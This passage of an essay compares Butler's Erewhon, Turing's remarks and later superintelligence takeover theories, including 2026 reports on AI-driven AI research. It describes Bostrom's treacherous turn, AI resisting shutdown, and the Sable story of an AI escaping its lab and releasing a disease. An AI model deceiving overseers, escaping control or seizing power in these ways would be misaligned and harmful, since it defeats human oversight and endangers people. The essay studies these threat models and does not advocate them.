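Each further choice halves the probability that a machine would match the faked one by chance. With twenty choices about one machine in a million would match, and with thirty about one in a billion, while the experimenter has to fix only ten or twenty more places on the tape.

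However, the example compares teaching with pure luck, whereas evolution and Butler's selection by use both keep partial successes. Suppose that each of the ten right choices makes the machine slightly better by itself, and that somebody can always tell which of two machines is better. He can build one machine, then change one choice at a time, keeping the better version after each change. He needs at most eleven machines, not a thousand. Butler's buyers could do this too, since they only have to prefer the handier machine each time.

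The buyers would fail if the ten choices helped only when all of them were right. A machine with nine right would then be no handier than a machine with none, so buyers would have no reason to prefer it. A teacher who understood the machine well enough could set all ten at once. His advantage over the buyers therefore depends largely on how much he understands, and Turing did not expect him to understand much, writing that a teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" his machine.

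### One teacher and many buyers

Turing's teacher and Butler's buyers can both judge a machine by what it does without knowing how it works, but they want different things from it. In Butler's account, an owner chooses an engine because it burns less coal, and nobody chooses the long-run result. Turing's experimenter wants an intelligent machine from the start and rejects the ones that learn badly.

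Turing's account doesn't depend on customers either. When *The Times* interviewed him in 1949, he said that Manchester University was interested in the possibilities of machines "for their own sake". That is nearly the opposite of selection by use. As long as somebody funds the work, a laboratory can spend years on a machine that is no use to anyone, and so develop it through stages at which no buyer would have wanted it.

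A lone experimenter can also stop. In the Book of the Machines, no single owner could halt the progress of machinery, because his competitors would carry on without him. Turing's account of the child machine includes neither competitors nor a population that would starve if the machines stopped, and Butler uses both to explain how people could lose control without a fight. Butler's argument about competition would also apply to several laboratories racing each other, but Turing didn't discuss this.

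### Rival species in the 1948 report

Gonçalves thinks Turing was already using Butler in 1948, two years before Turing cited him. Turing's report of that year lists objections to intelligent machinery, starting with people's unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. Turing says the same situation arises with the possibility of "our being superseded by some other animal species". He considers this almost as disagreeable and its theoretical possibility "indisputable". Gonçalves reads this as Turing's first expression of the core idea of the Book of the Machines, that machines are a species that could evolve to surpass people.

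Turing does not go that far. He compares machines with a rival species to describe a reluctance that people feel in both cases. He does not call machines a rival species, and nothing in the objection is about machines evolving. He calls the objection "purely emotional" and says it does not really need an answer.

Other people besides Butler also imagined a successor to mankind. Anyone who accepted Darwin's theory could see that no species is guaranteed to stay dominant, and Butler said in 1863 that he had often heard people debate what the successor would be. H. G. Wells speculated in the 1890s about animals that might replace us, and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers overthrow mankind, reached the London stage in 1923.

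The feeling Turing describes matches Butler more closely. The Erewhonian professor who wrote the treatise is as horrified by the idea that another race could surpass his own as by the idea that his ancestors were not human. Turing also pairs two unwelcome thoughts and treats the dislike of them as a single feeling. He could have had the professor in mind, but he could as easily have been thinking of people he had met.

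Turing used the comparison again in a radio talk in May 1951, this time with pigs and rats. He said that people no longer worry about being overtaken by these animals because they have lived with them for a long time without seeing them grow much cleverer, but that the danger from machines is much closer. The contrast between animals that develop slowly and machines that develop quickly is in Butler's letter and in the Book of the Machines, but it is missing from the 1948 objection. Gonçalves's case would be stronger if it rested on the 1951 talk, which Turing gave after he had listed *Erewhon* in print.

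### Influence or resemblance?

Another of Turing's 1950 arguments is closer to Butler than the remark about species. Some people argue that a man cannot be a machine because no set of rules covers everything he does. Turing replies that a man may still obey laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak", and that failing to find such laws would not show that there are none. He had written a small programme for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the next one, although the machine followed fixed rules.

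"The Book of the Machines" argues in the same way about the train driver, who seems free only because nobody knows all the forces that act on him. The argument is in chapter 25, one of the three that Turing listed. Turing improved on it by giving the example of a real machine that follows fixed laws and still can't be predicted from outside. But the idea that human behaviour follows fixed laws was old by 1950, and Turing mentions Laplace elsewhere in the paper, so he did not need to get it from *Erewhon*.

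Gonçalves also invites a comparison between the imitation game and the clockwork mouse in Butler's *Unconscious Memory*, which people might at first mistake for a living animal. Turing could have heard of the mouse from Furbank, but there is no evidence that he did. The two examples also differ, because the mouse deceives people by how it looks and moves, while Turing hides the machine from the questioner so that its looks cannot matter. Butler was asking whether the toy was alive, and Turing was asking whether a machine could think.

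Butler and Turing differed on consciousness. Furbank summed up Butler's later position as the view that if everything had to be either all mind or no mind, "we might as well plump for all mind". Turing accepted that there was some mystery about consciousness, but he didn't think anyone had to solve it before deciding whether machines can think. He therefore didn't need the examples of potatoes and eggshells with which the Book of the Machines begins.

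Gonçalves (2022) calls *Erewhon* "one of the key influences on Turing", a stronger claim than this evidence supports. Turing could have met the idea that people are a kind of machine much earlier, in Edwin Brewster's *Natural Wonders Every Child Should Know*, a popular science book he was given at about age ten. Brewster wrote that the body is a machine, and Turing later said the book had opened his eyes to science. His ideas about how to build an intelligent machine owe more to his own work on computers, and to thinking about how children learn, than to *Erewhon*.

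Turing probably went back to the Book of the Machines around 1950 and had it in mind when he wrote about machines overtaking people. It is guesswork to say that the book first made him want to build an intelligent machine, or that it gave him the idea of the child machine. The only idea he explicitly took from Butler comes at the end of his talk and concerns how the machines would take control.

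## What did Turing mean by machines taking control "in the way" of Erewhon?

Turing's reference to *Erewhon* is half a sentence long, and readers disagree about whether he was joking or giving a warning. It is also unclear which part of the novel he had in mind. He did give reasons for expecting machines to take control, but very few of them are Butler's.

### Turing's takeover beside Butler's

| | Turing's talk (about 1951) | Butler's letter (1863) | *Erewhon* (1872) |
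|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Thinking machines soon outstrip people, and take control "at some stage" | "In the course of ages" | No date, but those who welcome the change expect ten thousand years or more |
| Death | Machines do not die | Machines die, though never in every part at once | Machines still have dead for people to bury |
| Conversation | Machines sharpen their wits by talking to each other | None | Machines may one day hear and speak |
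| Wants | A teacher gives the machine pleasure and pain | Machines want nothing | Engines do not yet seem conscious of any wants |
| Opposition | Religious people and intellectuals object to building the machines | Butler calls for "war to the death" | A country bans recent machines and fights a civil war |
| Why people lose control | Machines become cleverer than people | People spend more and more of their lives tending machines | People come to depend on machines, and competition and comfort keep them buying better ones |

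The difference in speed is smaller than it looks. Turing says that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip people, but he doesn't say how long they would then take to gain control. They could be much cleverer than people for a century before they controlled anything. Butler's timeline also starts with the lever, while Turing's starts with the first machine that thinks, and he doesn't say in this talk when he expects it.

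Turing's remark that the machines won't die matters mainly because his machines learn. In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, he imagines a schoolmaster who teaches the machine and a mechanic who keeps it running. If the mechanic suspects a fault, he may return the machine to an earlier position and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there. A breakdown would then mean repeating a few lessons, whereas a person's death destroys most of what he has learned. In 1863 Butler accepted that his machines die but made light of it, asking "what machine dies entirely in every part at one and the same instant?" He could do so because steam engines don't learn, so no learning is lost when one is scrapped.

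Turing also gives his machine something like wants. The schoolmaster has two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. When the machine has to choose, it looks up what it did in similar situations and how well that turned out. Later it learns to treat other things as desirable because they have often accompanied pleasure. A machine like this might use its control to get those things, unlike the contented successors in Butler's letter.

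Turing starts the talk by setting aside the kind of machine Butler wrote about. He says that most commercial machinery does one specific job repeatedly, and that this persuades many people that no machine can think. Butler's takeover happens almost entirely through commercial machinery, while Turing's needs a machine that can learn to deal with a far greater range of situations.

Turing's talk never mentions dependence, trade or comfort, which mostly explain how machines gain control in Butler's account. This omission is weaker evidence than it seems that Turing meant something different. People often cite a book to avoid explaining what is in it, and Turing could expect many of his listeners to know *Erewhon*. If he wanted to say that people would drift into depending on their machines, naming the novel was a quick way to do it.

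### The outcome or the manner

On the simplest reading, Turing meant only that machines would end up in control. His argument is complete without Butler, and *Erewhon* just supplies a familiar name for the result. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021) explains the allusion by quoting Butler's question about whether people are "creating our successors in the supremacy of the Earth". Turing's wording also fits this reading, since he refers to a way that "is mentioned" in the novel, a casual description of an argument that fills three chapters.

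But if Turing meant only that machines would end up in control, he didn't need to mention *Erewhon*. It would also be a strange example, since its machines never win, whereas the artificial workers in Čapek's *R.U.R.* do. Perhaps Turing preferred Butler because he expected the machines to take over without a violent revolt. Or perhaps he liked *Erewhon* better, as his mother's memoir suggests.

The alternative is to take "in the way" literally, in which case Turing was predicting that machines would slowly go from servant to master, as Butler described. The best support for this reading is Turing's February 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, which Gonçalves quotes at length. The lecture was about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer Turing had designed for the National Physical Laboratory. He divided the people who would work with it into masters, who plan its instructions,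 and servants, who feed it cards. As time went on, he said, the calculator would "take over the functions both of masters and of servants". A device that followed curves, for example, could replace the girls who read off values and punched them on cards. The masters could lose their work one technique at a time, because once a technique became stereotyped, somebody could write instructions for the computer to carry it out.

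This is probably the closest Turing came to describing a gradual takeover like Butler's. Each step saves somebody some trouble, and nobody has to decide to hand over everything. But Turing was talking about who would do the work in a computing laboratory, and a machine that does its masters' jobs doesn't yet have power over them.

In the talk of about 1951, Turing also describes a machine that has no hands or feet and communicates by typewriter. Such a machine could control people only if they got used to following the advice it typed. This closely resembles Butler's picture, but it is weak evidence at best of what Turing meant, because he mentions the missing hands and feet to explain why the machine would spend its time on chess, Go and possibly bridge, and engineers might build later machines differently.

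The strongest objection to the literal reading is that Turing and Butler give different causes for the takeover. In the Book of the Machines, people could stay cleverer than their machines for ever and still be unable to give them up, because they would starve without them. Turing's talk gives no reason to expect a takeover by machines that stay less clever than people. He may have borrowed the quiet manner of Butler's takeover without its causes, but "in the way" would then mean little more than "without a revolution".

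### The ban as the reaction to expect

Turing spends the first part of his last paragraph on the people who will object to intelligent machines, so perhaps he cited *Erewhon* as a story about such objections. The parallel is quite good, since Turing expects opposition from intellectuals and in the novel an intellectual starts the reaction against machines. Butler makes the treatise author "one of the most learned professors of hypothetics", the Erewhonian study of imaginary cases, and says that he "carried the country with him". According to Standard Ebooks' *The Colleges of Unreason—Continued*, the victors in the civil war that followed wiped out every trace of opposition, and three centuries later only a lunatic would have dreamed of bringing back the forbidden inventions.

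The grammar of Turing's sentence counts against this reading. He says that the machines will take control in the way the novel mentions, not that people will resist in that way, and his remarks about opposition come several sentences earlier. The novel's plot also counts against it, because the Erewhonians destroyed their machines to stop them from ever taking control, and they succeeded. If Turing had expected people to react as the Erewhonians did, he should have concluded that the machines would not take over.

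The timing also differs. Turing's opponents object to building machines that don't exist yet, while the Erewhonians smashed machines they had used for generations. Turing may still have had the novel in mind when he wrote about the opposition, since he was about to name the book. That would explain why the two subjects appear in one paragraph, but it wouldn't change the meaning of the sentence.

### Mocking the fear

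Several readers think Turing didn't expect machines to take control. Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, argues that Turing, following Butler, "poked fun at the fear of out-of-control AI". She calls this "gentle mockery", though with a serious edge, because Turing seemed almost to welcome a humbling lesson for the human race. Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reads Turing's citation of *Erewhon*, a satire, as a signal that his words were ironic.

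Turing had plenty to mock. Newspapers in the 1940s warned that "the controlled monster" could become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". When the National Physical Laboratory showed off a pilot model of Turing's computer, the press found it nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. Turing also liked to joke about serious subjects. Denis Williams, a contemporary at King's College, recalled that with him "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". In 1949 the *British Medical Journal* assumed that he probably hadn't meant his remark about machines and sonnets "to be taken too seriously". Ball, in *Was the Turing test always meaningless?*, finds the same playfulness in Turing's 1950 paper and thinks people have wrongly turned its test into a serious benchmark.

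Readers often count Jack Copeland on this side, because in *The Essential Turing* (2004) he called the end of the talk "comic-strip stuff". Gonçalves takes him to mean that the passage is childish comedy. But Copeland had just called the takeover a "now hackneyed" vision of the future. He may have meant that later writers had worn the idea out, so although his remark dismisses the passage, it doesn't show that Turing was joking.

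Turing's reference to a satire is poor evidence that he was being ironic, because the inference depends on what the satire was about. Proudfoot quotes the treatise's demand for an immediate stop to mechanical progress and says that Butler was "of course" ridiculing opponents of the machine age. This is partly true, since the Erewhonians' long debate about the mangle makes the ban look silly. But Butler said his target was the misuse of analogy. A reader could also enjoy the satire and still think the treatise author had noticed something important, as many later admirers of the book have done.

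The text of the talk is a bigger problem for the view that Turing was joking. He tells his listeners that intellectuals are probably mistaken to fear losing their jobs, but he reassures them by telling them to expect a greater danger, that machines will take control. That would be a very odd way to make fun of the fear of a takeover.

Both pieces also conflate Turing's two talks. Oxford University Press presents his remark about the pig and the rat as something he added while citing *Erewhon*, but he made it in the other broadcast. Proudfoot takes from that broadcast his estimate that thinking machines will almost certainly come "within the next millennium", if they come at all, and joins it to his prediction that machines will take control with the words "And then". Joining the two makes the takeover seem more remote than it does in the talk where Turing names Butler, in which he gives no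 date and stresses how quickly machines would improve once they could think.

### A satire on intellectuals

Gonçalves agrees that Turing was being ironic but thinks he also had a serious point. He asks why Turing would have wanted to humble the whole human race, and answers that Turing was aiming at people who looked down on others, above all intellectuals protecting their own position.

The 1947 lecture is his best evidence. Turing predicted that the computer would take over the masters' work, but said that the masters might refuse to let this happen. They would "surround the whole of their work with mystery" and make excuses in "well chosen gibberish" whenever anyone made a dangerous suggestion. He called this a very real danger. He also had reason to be annoyed with particular people. A few months earlier the laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, had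 told *The Times* that the new machines would "in no way replace thought". The mathematician Douglas Hartree had written to the same paper that they could do only precisely what they were instructed to do.

Turing returned several times to intellectuals' fear of thinking machines. In 1948 he said that intellectual people had more to lose than others from a mechanical rival. In 1950 he named the "heads in the sand" objection, that thinking machines would be too dreadful to believe in. He expected it to be strong among intellectuals because they value thinking more highly than others do. In the talk that cites *Erewhon*, he described intellectuals as afraid for their jobs. Gonçalves compares Turing with the philosopher David Hume, who used irony to express opinions his society would not have tolerated if stated bluntly.

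*Erewhon* suits this reading well, though Gonçalves's case mostly rests on Turing's own writings. The chapter just before the Book of the Machines satirizes professors who resemble Turing's masters and their use of mystery and gibberish. The Professor of Worldly Wisdom, who is president of the Society for the Suppression of Useless Knowledge, tells the narrator, "It is not our business to help students to think for themselves". He fails one student for not being vague enough and another for being right too often. His colleagues hate to give an opinion on anything more controversial than the weather.

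## How does Butler's takeover differ from a sudden one by a superintelligence?

Turing gave only brief reasons why thinking machines would soon outstrip people. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with him on wartime codebreaking, added the stronger reason that a clever enough machine could design its own successors. Later writers used this idea to build a picture of machine takeover quite unlike Butler's. In it, people lose control within a few years, or even days, to a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than they are at practically everything.

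### Good's explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

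The argument shows that such a machine would be a better designer than any engineer, but not that the improvements would keep coming at a useful rate. Suppose the first redesign adds 50% to the machine's original ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. Ability then goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and never reaches 2. So Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong.

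Good didn't forecast a takeover either. He thought that the survival of man depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a proviso quoted in full in the talk *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had said that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

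### From explosion to takeover

Later writers doubted that anyone would manage this, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued the point at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls the transition from roughly human ability to superintelligence a takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

The length of the takeoff affects whether one project can gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. One project might be six months ahead of its rival. If its machine goes from human level to superintelligence in a week, the rival is still months short of human level when that week ends. If the machine takes ten years, the two projects go through nearly the whole takeoff together, and neither gets far ahead.

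Bostrom also argues that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, even a silly one like making paper clips. Almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. A machine that understood this would behave well while it was weak and turn on people only when it expected to win. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are more certain of the outcome. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) they argue that engineers grow modern AI systems more than they design them. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the system will end up with. They expect a superintelligence made this way to pursue strange goals that leave no room for people, and to kill everyone in the process.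 They think we can predict that it would win without knowing how, just as a chess player facing a champion can expect to lose without being able to predict the champion's moves.

Their book includes a story about an AI called Sable, which secretly copies itself out of the company that made it and later releases an engineered disease. People then give AI systems more computers and robots to find treatments and do the jobs of the sick. The resulting dependence is also central to Butler's account, but Sable brings it about on purpose, while Butler's vapour-engines have no purposes.

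### The two takeovers side by side

| | Butler's takeover | The sudden takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Who improves the machines | People, who keep choosing the handier ones | Mostly the machines |
| Speed | "In the course of ages" | Days to a few years after machines match people |
| One agent or many | Countless machines and owners, with no common plan | Usually one machine, or copies of it working together |
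| Do machines need aims of their own? | No | Yes, though the aims need not be hostile |
| Is there a conflict? | Those who welcome the change expect none | A short one, which people may lose before they know of it |
| What people notice | Better and cheaper goods | Helpful machines, until the machines are strong enough to stop helping |
| Can people turn back? | Yes, at a cost that keeps rising | Yes, fairly cheaply, until suddenly they can't |
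| What becomes of people | They live like well-kept horses and dogs | They probably die |

The row about aims shows the sharpest difference between the two pictures. Proof that machines can never want anything would defeat Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, but a country could still become unable to live without its engines. If somebody found a reliable way to make machines want to serve people, Good's explosion would be mostly good news, but Butler's problem would be as bad as before, because his machines come to rule by serving well.

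The row about turning back matters most to anyone who wants to prevent either takeover. In Butler's account people could always smash the machines, but they don't because a growing number of them would starve. In the sudden account the superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so nobody depends on it, and people who refuse to build it give up only what it might have done for them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international ban on the work before anybody succeeds, enforced by monitoring the large collections of computer chips the work needs. The treatise author asked for something much harder, that people destroy machines they had used for up to three centuries.

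### Effort and difficulty

Bostrom expresses the technical difference in a simple formula:

rate of improvement = effort applied / difficulty of improving

Nick Bostrom calls the effort put into improving a machine's intelligence "optimization power" and the difficulty of improving it "recalcitrance". In Butler's account, the effort comes from engineers and from the buyers whose spending directs the engineers' work. Machines help to make other machines, but people design the improvements. In an intelligence explosion, the machine supplies most of the effort, so each improvement increases the effort that goes into the next.

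The following example is an illustration, with numbers that come from neither Butler nor Bostrom. Let *I* be a machine's ability, starting at 1, and keep the difficulty fixed at 1. If people alone supply one unit of effort a year, ability grows by 1 a year and reaches 31 after 30 years. Now let the machine add effort equal to a tenth of its own ability:

dI/dt = 1 + 0.1 × I

I(t) = 11e^(0.1t) − 10

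| Years | Ability, people alone | Ability, with the machine's help | Machine's share of the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| 6 | 7 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 11 | 20 | 67% |
| 20 | 21 | 71 | 88% |
| 30 | 31 | 211 | 95% |

The two contributions are equal when *I* is 10, after about six years. Bostrom calls this point the crossover, because from then on the machine's own work drives most of its improvement. Somebody who watched only the results could easily miss it, because the machine's ability is 10 instead of the 7 it would have reached through people's work alone. By year 30 its ability is almost seven times what people alone would have achieved.

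These results assume that the difficulty of improvement stays fixed. Suppose instead that it rises in proportion to ability, so that a machine ten times as able is ten times as hard to improve. People alone would then raise its ability to about 8 after 30 years, and with the machine's help they would raise it to about 10. By then the machine does half the work, yet its ability grows by only 0.2 a year, compared with 1.1 at the start. A crossover can therefore happen without an explosion. If improvement gets easier instead, with the difficulty equal to 1 divided by *I*, the formula gives infinite ability after about 2.4 years, which means only that it no longer describes a real machine.

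Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth. Yudkowsky, who wrote a long technical paper on how much a mind would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself, labelled the subject "An Open Problem". Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, looks at improvements in AI software that help mainly in very large training runs. In his invented example, a method gives a 1.1-fold gain in a small run and a 4-fold gain in one that uses 100,000 times as much computation. If many past gains were like this, they came partly from bigger computers, and an AI that improved only software could not count on repeating them. Davidson accepts that this counts against an intelligence explosion, but he thinks the effect is small, based on his guess about how AI companies measure their progress.

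### Between Butler and Good

The formula gives more or less Butler's world when the machine's contribution is zero, and Good's when that contribution far exceeds the human one and the difficulty allows. A real takeover could fall anywhere between these two extremes.

Turing's picture falls in between. His machines learn from experience and from each other, so they contribute to their own improvement, but in the talk that mentions *Erewhon* they don't design their successors. He said they would "not take long" to outstrip people, which fits neither ten thousand years nor a single weekend. An intelligence explosion could also happen in many machines at once. Yudkowsky's paper distinguishes local explosions from distributed ones, and a distributed one would look more like Butler's crowd of machines than like Sable.

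Butler came close to describing the turning point. Whether machines can reproduce without people is in doubt in both the letter and *Erewhon*, and gaining that ability would be a threshold much like Bostrom's crossover. As long as people have to make the machines, people set the pace, and somebody has a reason to keep people fed. Once machines can reproduce without them, neither is guaranteed.

Butler's test and Bostrom's crossover don't match exactly. A factory that only made identical copies of itself would reproduce but never improve, and an AI that rewrote its own software could pass Bostrom's crossover while people still built every chip it ran on. But both tests are meant to identify the point when machines can do without people. Butler never said what would happen after that point, and a sudden takeover is one possibility.

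### How far AI now improves AI

Good's idea stopped being purely hypothetical in 2026, when AI companies began to report how much of the work their own systems do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term recursive self-improvement for an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "We are not there yet", but adds that recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025.

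The amount of code a team writes is a poor measure of its progress, since eight times as much code may not get it eight times as far. Outside academics quoted in Scientific American were unimpressed. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, said AI companies were jumping on the "hype train" of self-improvement, and Giansiracusa saw no real cause for concern.

By September, Anthropic's chief executive was more alarmed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

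The best outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny, a site that reports on AI, summarises the main figures in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself.

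These figures allow a rough estimate of how close Anthropic is to Bostrom's crossover. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase of 1, which is 40% of the present pace. If the new pace is 3, AI's share is 53%, and if it is 1.3, the share is 18%. The estimate assumes that AI added nothing to the old pace and that the contributions add up, and neither is quite true. Still, by METR's central guess, Anthropic is short of the crossover, though the range of plausible figures includes it.

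Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. Lorica still finds the result significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

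Two critics think METR credits AI with too much. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers also need computers on which to test their ideas, and that Anthropic would have bought more of them as its researchers sped up. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

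If AI doubles the labour and computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. To double the pace through labour alone, AI would have to multiply the labour by about 3.5. After counting the extra computing power, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the speed-up below 50%, which by the arithmetic above is less than a quarter of the present pace.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused any of the speed-up. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Nobody credited that jump to AI assistants, which weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's jump in late 2025 could be a later instance of the same one-time gain from the same kind of training. This is a serious objection, and METR partly accepts it, since it thinks other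 factors probably played a part in late 2025. The objection is less convincing for the months since then, when the assistants have become much better.

A small experiment gives clearer evidence of cause, though about a narrower question. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), two researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and gave each person eight hours to make an AI training script run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with its predecessor, Opus 4.6, got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task, but faster training scripts help to build the next model.

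In all these cases a person is still in charge of the work, but *Erewhon* offers two ways to describe that person's role. A researcher who hands ten hours of programming to Claude could be using it as a limb, as the rival author would say, or could be a driver with less and less to do. To apply Bostrom's formula, somebody has to decide whether the effort is the researcher's or Claude's.

### Measuring the machine's share

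If the two takeovers differ in the machine's share of the effort, measuring that share would help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies divide their computing power.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" and that loss has drawbacks as the basis of a limit. In his example, given in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*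 (2026), three successive Claude models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability, because later training had improved them. Kaplan would also track what the finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how large a part AI plays in developing new systems.

The size of a training run is no better a warning sign. Most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. Butler's readers could see the railways being built, but the early part of an intelligence explosion might show up only in a company's private records.

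In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### A wait between generations

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law in November that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. He describes self-improvement as "a broad spectrum" (quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). At one end, companies have for years used AI for chores such as writing code to filter data. At the other, an AI builds its successor, which builds the next, without any human taking part or understanding what is happening. Amodei wants to draw a line between the two by barring a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days,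 from using a much stronger new model to improve future ones.

Because of the wait, the machine's contribution in the formula depends on last season's machine. The wait matters little when progress is slow, because the old model is nearly as good as the new one, but it matters more as progress speeds up.

The wait may still not slow AI development enough. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and negotiate with China. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that safety and security work is exempt. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares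 this to slowing down from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when he thinks the driver should stop.

Amodei's wait is better targeted than the Erewhonian ban, which applied to machines according to their age. It restricts one dangerous use, machines improving machines, and leaves other uses alone. For the same reason, it does nothing about Butler's takeover. Customers could start to rely on a new model the day it came out, and the wait would not slow their growing dependence on it.

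Amodei also rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He is in much the same position as the mill-owner who buys a loom because his competitor has one.

### What each side can say to the other

Someone who expects a sudden takeover can object that Butler's timetable assumes human engineers. Ten thousand years may be a fair guess while people do the work, but it can't be used to predict the pace once machines do most of it. In *Erewhon*, custom reconciles people to the machines because each step is small and they have a lifetime to get used to it. Custom couldn't reconcile them to steps that came every few weeks.

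He can add that selection by use is a poor test of a machine that has aims, because buyers keep the machines that serve them well, and a machine waiting for its chance to take over would do that too. Butler had no reason to worry about this, since a vapour-engine can't pretend. The comfortable ending would no longer follow either, because a superintelligence with its own robots would need people even less than a modern farmer needs horses.

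Butler's side can fairly reply that although an AI may redesign its software overnight, people still have to build the chip factories and power stations, and in Tadepalli's model computing power counts for nearly as much as labour. A leader also gains Bostrom's decisive advantage only if the takeoff is shorter than its lead, and Parekh reports Amodei as saying that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimates a doubling of the pace, which is nowhere near enough to turn a lead like that into command of the world. It would probably leave several companies racing each other, each afraid to stop.

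Butler's side can also say that the sudden account puts the loss of control too late. A machine could seize power much more easily in a country that already ran its hospitals, farms and armies by machine and could not switch them off. On this view the treacherous turn, if it ever came, would complete a transfer of control that customers had been making for years. Yudkowsky and Soares need not disagree, since Sable gets much of its power from people who think they need it. But they would answer that dependence alone leaves people alive and able to change their minds, however painfully, while a superintelligence with the wrong aims does not.

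## Does choosing machines for their usefulness produce servants or masters?

The treatise author and his opponents disagree about whether machines that people keep for their usefulness will stay servants. Selection by use guarantees only that someone found each surviving machine worth having when they chose it, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

A machine chosen for its usefulness can still do harm. It may only seem useful, or it may be useful to its owner and bad for his neighbours. It may also be useful at every step while people slowly lose the ability to do without it, as in the treatise. Several writers since 1997 have made arguments of the same form as Butler's and supplied parts that he left out.

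### Partners and parasites

The historian George Dyson is the only one of them who starts from Butler. He named his book, *Darwin Among the Machines*, after Butler's letter of 1863. In excerpts published the same year as the book (Dyson, 1997), he quotes Butler's later suggestion that machines might become complicated enough to count as living. He adds the theory of symbiogenesis, which holds that complex organisms arose when simpler ones joined together.

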